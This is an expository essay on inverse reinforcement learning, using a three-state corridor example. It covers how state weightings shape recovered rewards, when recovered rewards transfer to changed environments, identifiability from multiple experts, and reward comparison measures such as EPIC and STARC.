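An older comparison by Boularias and colleagues shows that spreading the starting states evenly does not guarantee a better reward. On a 50-by-50 grid with uniformly distributed starts, a maximum-entropy method that first had to learn the transitions failed to recover the high reward at the goal, and the resulting policy had an average reward of zero. On a simulated racetrack, where every run began on the same line, the same method recovered a reward close to the true one. The researchers blame the uniform starts for making the learned transition model of the grid inaccurate. But the method also had less to learn on the racetrack, where it already knew which states could follow each action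 and had to estimate only one success probability. The researchers' own method, which needs no model of the transitions, recovered a reward similar to the expert's on the grid after only ten sampled paths.

More recent evidence concerns the learned policy rather than the reward. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study learners that cannot copy the expert exactly, such as a robot inserting a peg into a hole without a human's sense of touch. Their method alternates between choosing a reward under which the expert does much better than the learner's policies so far and improving the policy for that reward. To save time, the learner can start practising from states in the expert's recordings. But a robot that learns the second half of a backflip this way may be unable to reach the halfway point on its own.

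They prove that adding practice states helps if a good policy within the learner's abilities would visit those states. Their experiments on control and locomotion tasks support this. The practice states affect which policies the learner finds, and the next reward depends on those policies. Changing the practice states should therefore change the recovered reward, though they did not measure by how much.

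### Uniform, visited or deployment weights

Uniform weights are a reasonable choice when nobody knows where an agent will use the reward. They also ensure that every region has some influence, which sampling from the expert's visits does not. But which weights are uniform depends on how we describe the states. If we replace state 1 of the corridor with four identical copies, uniform weights give the copies together four times the weight of state 2 or 3. This is above the threshold, so the program with bounds of −1 and 1 now returns a reward of 1 for state 2 instead of −1, although neither the environment nor the expert has changed. Similarly, in a continuous space, uniform weights over the logarithm of speed give more weight to low speeds than uniform weights over speed itself.

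Weighting states by the expert's visits favours those with the most evidence, where the expert has also had the most practice and its choices are more likely to be optimal. Such weights can improve the result even when the whole policy is known. Starting from state 1, the expert spends half its discounted time in state 1 and a quarter in each of the other two states. With features A and B, the penalised sum returns (0, −1, 1) under these weights, a correct reward with a tie in state 1, whereas uniform weights return the incorrect (0, −2, 1). With only the feature "in state 2", however, the same visit-based weights return the zero reward. They also give no weight to states the expert avoids, which may be where a rival policy does better, as the bound with the visitation ratio showed.

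If the purpose is to train an agent, a third option is to weight states by the agent's expected use. A company that records drivers mainly on motorways but will deploy its cars in towns has good reason to give town streets more weight than their share of the recordings. It still needs some evidence about how the expert drives in towns. De Farias and Van Roy's planning bound supports weighting by expected use, because the bound depends on the error in the states that the resulting policy visits.

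Those states depend on the recovered reward, and repeatedly adjusting the weights may not converge. Suppose an agent will start in state 1 of the corridor and the only feature is again "in state 2". Uniform weights give β = −1, so the agent stays in state 1. Putting all the weight on state 1 gives β = 1, so the agent goes to state 2 and may then move back and forth between states 2 and 3. If it does, it spends half its discounted time in state 1, a third in state 2 and a sixth in state 3. Using these fractions as weights gives β = 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer any action.

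A user can run the program under several plausible weightings to find out which problem they have. If the rewards differ but none has a negative margin in any state, the expert's behaviour does not determine the reward, and the user needs further evidence or a deliberate rule for choosing among them. If the rewards have negative margins in different states, the user should first impose hard constraints. If only trivial rewards then remain, either the features are inadequate or the expert is not optimal, and changing the weighting will not help.

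## Does the recovered reward still work in other states and changed environments?

A reward that satisfies every optimality constraint in one environment can still lead to bad decisions in another. For example, different state weights selected the rewards (−1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1) in the corridor, and the expert is optimal from every state under both.

The corridor now changes in two ways. The agent gets a third action in state 2, "stay", and going right from state 2 succeeds only half the time. When it fails, the agent goes back to state 1. The table shows what the agent collects from state 2 under three plans.

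| Plan from state 2 | Return under (−1, −1, 1) | Return under (−1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay forever | −2 | 2 |
| Try to cross once and, if that fails, return to state 2 and stay | −1 | 1.5 |
| Keep trying to cross | −0.86 | 1.43 |

The figure of −0.86 comes from the usual recursion. State 3 is worth 2, and a failed attempt puts the agent in state 1, which is worth −1 + 0.5V(2). So V(2) = −1 + 0.5 · (0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · (−1 + 0.5V(2))), which gives V(2) = −0.86.

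Crossing is best under the reward (−1, −1, 1), and staying is best under (−1, 1, 1). If the true reward is (−1, −1, 1), an agent that acts on (−1, 1, 1) stays in state 2 and loses about 1.14.

No check in the old corridor could have prevented this loss, not even requiring a positive margin in every state. The reward (0, 0.9, 1) has positive margins in all three states there, and it also makes the agent stay. A loss from an unchecked state, by contrast, can occur without any change to the environment. Checking only state 1 allowed the reward (0, 2, 1), under which an agent moves back and forth between states 2 and 3. If the true reward is (−1, −1, 1), the agent loses 1.33 by doing this from state 3 in the original corridor. Checking state 3 would have excluded (0, 2, 1).

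After shifting and rescaling, the rewards that fit the old corridor are (0, x, 1) with x from −1 to 1. In the changed corridor, staying in state 2 is best if x is above 2/3, never leaving state 1 is best if x is below −0.5, and going right everywhere is best otherwise. If x is uniformly distributed, the first case covers a sixth of the rewards and the second covers a quarter.

### Is a reward more transferable than a policy?

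Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. A policy only specifies actions for the environment it was made for, whereas a planner can use a reward to work out new behaviour when the environment changes.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, cite a similar argument by the economist Robert Lucas that people change their decision rules when their circumstances change, so forecasts based on the old rules fail. For example, to predict what a tax on financial transactions would do, we need to know what investors want from trading, which we can't determine from their past trades alone.

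This argument applies to the true reward. A recovered reward may transfer worse than the policy it came from. If the true reward in the changed corridor is (−1, −1, 1), copying "always right" from state 2 earns −0.86, the best possible return, while acting on the recovered reward (−1, 1, 1) earns −2.

Under other changes, the recovered reward works better than a copied policy. Suppose the two controls in the original corridor are swapped, so that "right" moves the agent left. A copied policy now takes the agent to state 1 and keeps it there. But a planner using any reward with x strictly between −1 and 1 still reaches state 3, because the agent can make the same moves as before by using the opposite controls. The ambiguity in x matters only when the best action in the new environment depends on x.

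Removing an option can have the same effect as adding one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A while A is reachable, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite option.

### Observing the expert in several environments

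Changing the corridor and observing the expert again can also narrow the range of possible x further than any number of recordings from the old corridor could. Let p be the probability that crossing from state 2 succeeds. A perfectly optimal expert sets out from state 1 only if x is at least −p, and tries to cross instead of staying in state 2 only if x is at most 2p/(1 + p). If the expert still does both when p is 0.01, x must lie between −0.01 and 0.02.

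Amin and Singh turn the idea into a general method for rewards that depend only on the state. They assume an experimenter who can set any transition probabilities and see the expert's complete policy each time. The experimenter first looks for the best state by pairing the states and letting the expert either stay or move to the other state in its pair. Each round halves the number of candidates. The same procedure finds the worst state.

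In every other state, the expert is then offered the same gamble between the best and worst states as in the two-question alignment test. Adjusting the odds each round narrows down where each state's reward lies between the worst and the best. Because each experiment tests all states at once, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, 27 environments are enough.

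Few experimenters have this much control. If only certain environments are available, Amin and Singh choose greedily, each time picking the one that is sure to rule out the most rewards that still fit. This takes more environments than the best possible strategy, by a logarithmic factor. They tested it on mazes of 100 cells, in which one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the experimenter could move the walls. With a single maze, even the best of 100 random layouts left an error above 5 in some cell. Watching the agent in several mazes reveals more because the different walls force it to make trade-offs. In one illustration, an agent heads for cell x until the walls put x at least 11 steps away and another cell, y, at most four steps away. It then goes to y, which shows how much less y is worth than x.

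One can also observe experts with different degrees of patience instead of changing the environment. In the original corridor, an expert with discount factor γ always goes right if x is between −γ/(1 − γ) and 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, the lower limit is −1. If an expert with a discount factor of 0.1 also always goes right, the lower limit rises to about −0.11. The upper limit is 1 for every discount factor.

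Cao and colleagues study experts whose choices are partly random, so that the action frequencies carry information too. Each expert maximises the reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, λ times the entropy of its action probabilities. If π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, the rewards that explain the expert are exactly

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where v can be any function of the state. The terms in v are potential shaping, so with n states one expert leaves n free numbers.

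A second expert with the same reward, but a different environment or discount factor, gives a second formula for R. Setting the two formulas equal produces a system of linear equations for the two unknown functions v. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is determined up to an added constant if this system determines both functions up to added constants. The scale of the reward is also determined, because they assume λ is known.

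*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a condition that a computer can check. The condition uses a matrix with one block of rows for each action a. Each block consists of I − γ₁P_a and I − γ₂P′_a side by side, where P_a and P′_a are the action's transition tables in the two environments. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1.

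If the experts share an environment and differ only in their discount factors, we only need to check that the differences between the actions' transition tables, stacked together, have rank n − 1. In the original corridor, subtracting the table for "left" from the table for "right" gives the rows (−1, 1, 0), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1). The third is the second minus the first, so the rank is 2, as required. Two experts with different known discount factors would therefore be enough to determine even a reward that depends on the action.

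The condition held in all 100 random problems that Rolland and colleagues generated, each with 18 states and five actions. Real problems tend to have more structure, and some kinds of structure make the condition fail. If part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, no number of experts can determine the reward. For example, a farmer may enjoy sunny days, but no choice of crops can reveal this because the farmer's actions don't affect the weather.

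Such an ambiguity is harmless as long as the new agent can't influence the weather either. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a condition for transfer to one particular new environment: observing another expert there must add no information about the reward. In a grid with changing winds, data from four experts who faced different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for new patterns, although the reward remained undetermined. In a 400-state model of a firm's investment decisions, data from two experts also left the reward undetermined, but restricting it to three known features (output, existing capital and new investment) determined it exactly.

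### When the environments are too similar

These results assume that we know the experts' action probabilities exactly. With a finite number of recordings, the recovered reward can be badly wrong even when the rank condition holds. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows this with a two-state example. The true reward is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. The actions have no effect in the first environment and a very small effect in the second, and that small effect is enough to satisfy the rank condition.

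Now reverse the sign of the reward. The first expert is still exactly optimal, because nothing it does matters, and the second is still nearly optimal. A learner with limited data could easily accept this reward. In a third environment, one action leads out of the good state and the other keeps the agent there. An agent trained on the reversed reward leaves the good state 64% of the time, compared with 34% for the expert. (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour put the loss at 4.81, but the transitions they state give about 1.1.)

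They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. Each environment has its own set of reward changes that leave behaviour unaffected. Leaving aside constants, which belong to both sets, let θ be the smallest angle between the two. If each expert falls short of optimal by at most e under the recovered reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

e / (ησ sin²(θ/2)),

where η and σ depend on the problem and on how randomly the experts act. The theorem requires experts who take every action with positive probability, and environments in which every policy visits every state at least a minimum share of the time. A small angle makes the bound large, and identical environments make it infinite.

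The bound can contain very large constants, such as a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, when the bonus is entropy, the discount factor is 0.9 and rewards lie between −λ and λ. The theorem is therefore more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting a loss. In experiments that support this use, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recovered rewards from two experts on a grid, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. With stronger winds, the angle was larger and the reward transferred better to a south wind and to a grid with relabelled actions.

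Data from only one expert can guarantee that the recovered reward transfers to similar environments, because the reward changes that the expert's behaviour can't rule out also have little effect there.

### Low error on the data, high loss in use

A recovered reward can also be accurate almost everywhere in the data and still produce a bad policy. Suppose the true corridor reward is (0, 0, 1), the learned reward is (5, 0, 1), and 99% of the data come from state 3, 0.9% from state 2 and 0.1% from state 1. The learned reward's average error on the data is 0.005. But in the original corridor, an agent that starts in state 3 and maximises this reward walks to state 1 and stays there. It collects 1 under the true reward, while staying in state 3 would have collected 2.

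A bound like the one for violations in off-path states applies here. Let e be the average error under the data distribution, and suppose that each state's share of discounted time is at most C times its share of the data, both under the best policy for the true reward and under the best policy for the learned reward. Replacing the true reward with the learned one then changes each policy's return by at most Ce/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most 2Ce/(1 − γ). In the example, the agent spends a quarter of its discounted time in state 1, which is 250 times that state's share of the data. The bound is 5, and the actual loss is 1.

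Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also object to judging a learned reward by its accuracy on a test set, because optimising the reward changes which states the agent visits. Training a policy on the learned reward and measuring its true return avoids this problem, but it takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may come from the policy training rather than the reward. Some researchers therefore compare reward functions directly.

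Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure for comparing two rewards, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It removes potential shaping from both rewards by subtracting suitable averages, then computes their correlation ρ over a coverage distribution of transitions that the user chooses. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so equivalent rewards are at distance 0 and opposite ones at distance 1.

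For rewards that depend only on the state, the distance depends on how often transitions in the coverage distribution end in each state. If they end equally often in all three states of the corridor, the rewards (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are 0.5 apart. If only 1% end in state 2 and the rest are split evenly between states 1 and 3, the distance falls to 0.1. If none end in state 2, the distance is zero, even though the two rewards lead to different behaviour in the changed corridor.

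Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from optimising the learned reward is at most

16K‖R‖ · distance/(1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward. K must be large enough that, at every time step, the best policies for the two rewards make no transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. The bound even applies to environments nobody has tried, as long as the coverage distribution includes what these policies do there. Spreading it evenly over all conceivable transitions always works, but K can then be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For the mountain-car grid, that is 622 million.

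They also designed a reward to make their own distance measure fail. In a maze where a moving point has to get around a wall, the reward "Mirage" equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Over transitions from an expert, its estimated distance from the true reward was 0.00005, no larger than the estimated distance between the true reward and itself. But policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward. Adding transitions from random behaviour to the expert's raised the distance to 0.397, because the two sets together covered the area around the spot. This worked because the researchers knew about the spot and could choose transitions that covered it.

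The same experiments include a less contrived failure. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a reward and a policy together. In two versions of it, these policies did well, with average returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards got −27.3 and −30.7 in the same maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the moves the original policies made, but not for those a new policy tries while it learns. Rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of paths did well both in that maze and in one with the wall moved, so not all learned rewards fail this way.

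Skalse, Farnik and colleagues' alternative, STARC, takes the environment's transitions into account. For finite problems, a small STARC distance between two rewards guarantees a small worst-case loss relative to the range of possible returns, and a large distance guarantees that the loss is large for some pair of policies. Two rewards are at distance zero only if they rank all policies in the same order, which is stricter than agreeing on the best one. The guarantee applies to the environment whose transitions were used in the calculation, so judging transfer requires the new environment's transitions. In almost 50,000 comparisons on small random problems, a STARC measure correlated at 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates are rougher in continuous spaces. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.9 instead of 0,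 though this was still smaller than their estimated distances to the other rewards tested.

Both measures require the true reward or a good substitute for it, so they are mainly useful for testing methods on problems where the answer is known.

### Inferring human aims from ordinary behaviour

If we infer what people want from their everyday behaviour, we only see them choose among the options they have. A more capable system will have other options. In the changed corridor, adding one action and making another less reliable was enough to make a harmless ambiguity harmful. As in the weather example, people can't set market prices by themselves, so their behaviour may not show how much they would like prices to be high or low. A system that can move prices would act on whatever preference the method happened to assign.

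Better planning can make the outcome worse even when the agent has no new options. Under the learned reward (5, 0, 1), an agent that looks only one move ahead stays in state 3, because state 2 has a reward of 0, and it gets the full true return of 2. An agent that plans two moves ahead finds state 1 and gets a true return of only 1. A test with a weak planner would therefore have given this reward a perfect result.

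One response is to keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of committing to one, as the Bayesian method of Ramachandran and Amir does. Returns are weighted sums of rewards, so an agent that maximises its expected return acts as if the average reward under that distribution were the true one. If the agent considers only (−1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1), it keeps trying to cross the changed corridor unless it gives (−1, 1, 1) a probability above 2/3. If it gives the two rewards equal probability, the most it can lose from state 2 is 0.57, half of the 1.14 that an agent committed to the wrong reward can lose.

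But the hedge depends on the prior. If the expert is perfectly optimal, more recordings from the old corridor don't change the relative odds of the two rewards, because both predict the recordings equally well (setting aside the tie in state 3 under (−1, 1, 1)), so an agent that starts 70% sure of the wrong reward stays 70% sure. Having the person and the machine work together doesn't necessarily help either. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that an early proposal for such cooperation used only a single environment, so the ambiguity remained.

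Uncertainty is more useful for deciding what to ask next. The most recent evidence for this is in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026). The learner asks for demonstrations in one environment at a time, chosen from a fixed list. It cycles through the list until its estimate of the reward is reliable enough, then repeatedly picks the environment where the expert's behaviour would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In the corridor, that would mean making the crossing less reliable until the expert's decision depends on x.

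After n rounds, the loss in the worst environment on the list is roughly proportional to 1/n, regardless of the list's length. In experiments, the alternatives needed up to five times as many demonstrations as this method to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The theory assumes finitely many states, known features and a known degree of randomness in the expert's choices. If the expert departs from these assumptions, this adds an error proportional to the expert's shortfall.

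The approach suits cases where the environment is easy to change and an expert's time is expensive. A robotics laboratory can vary the weight or friction of an object, and a driving simulator can vary the state of the road. But a person must be able to demonstrate what they want in every environment on the list. For environments outside the list, Villin and colleagues' bound includes an extra error that no number of demonstrations can remove.
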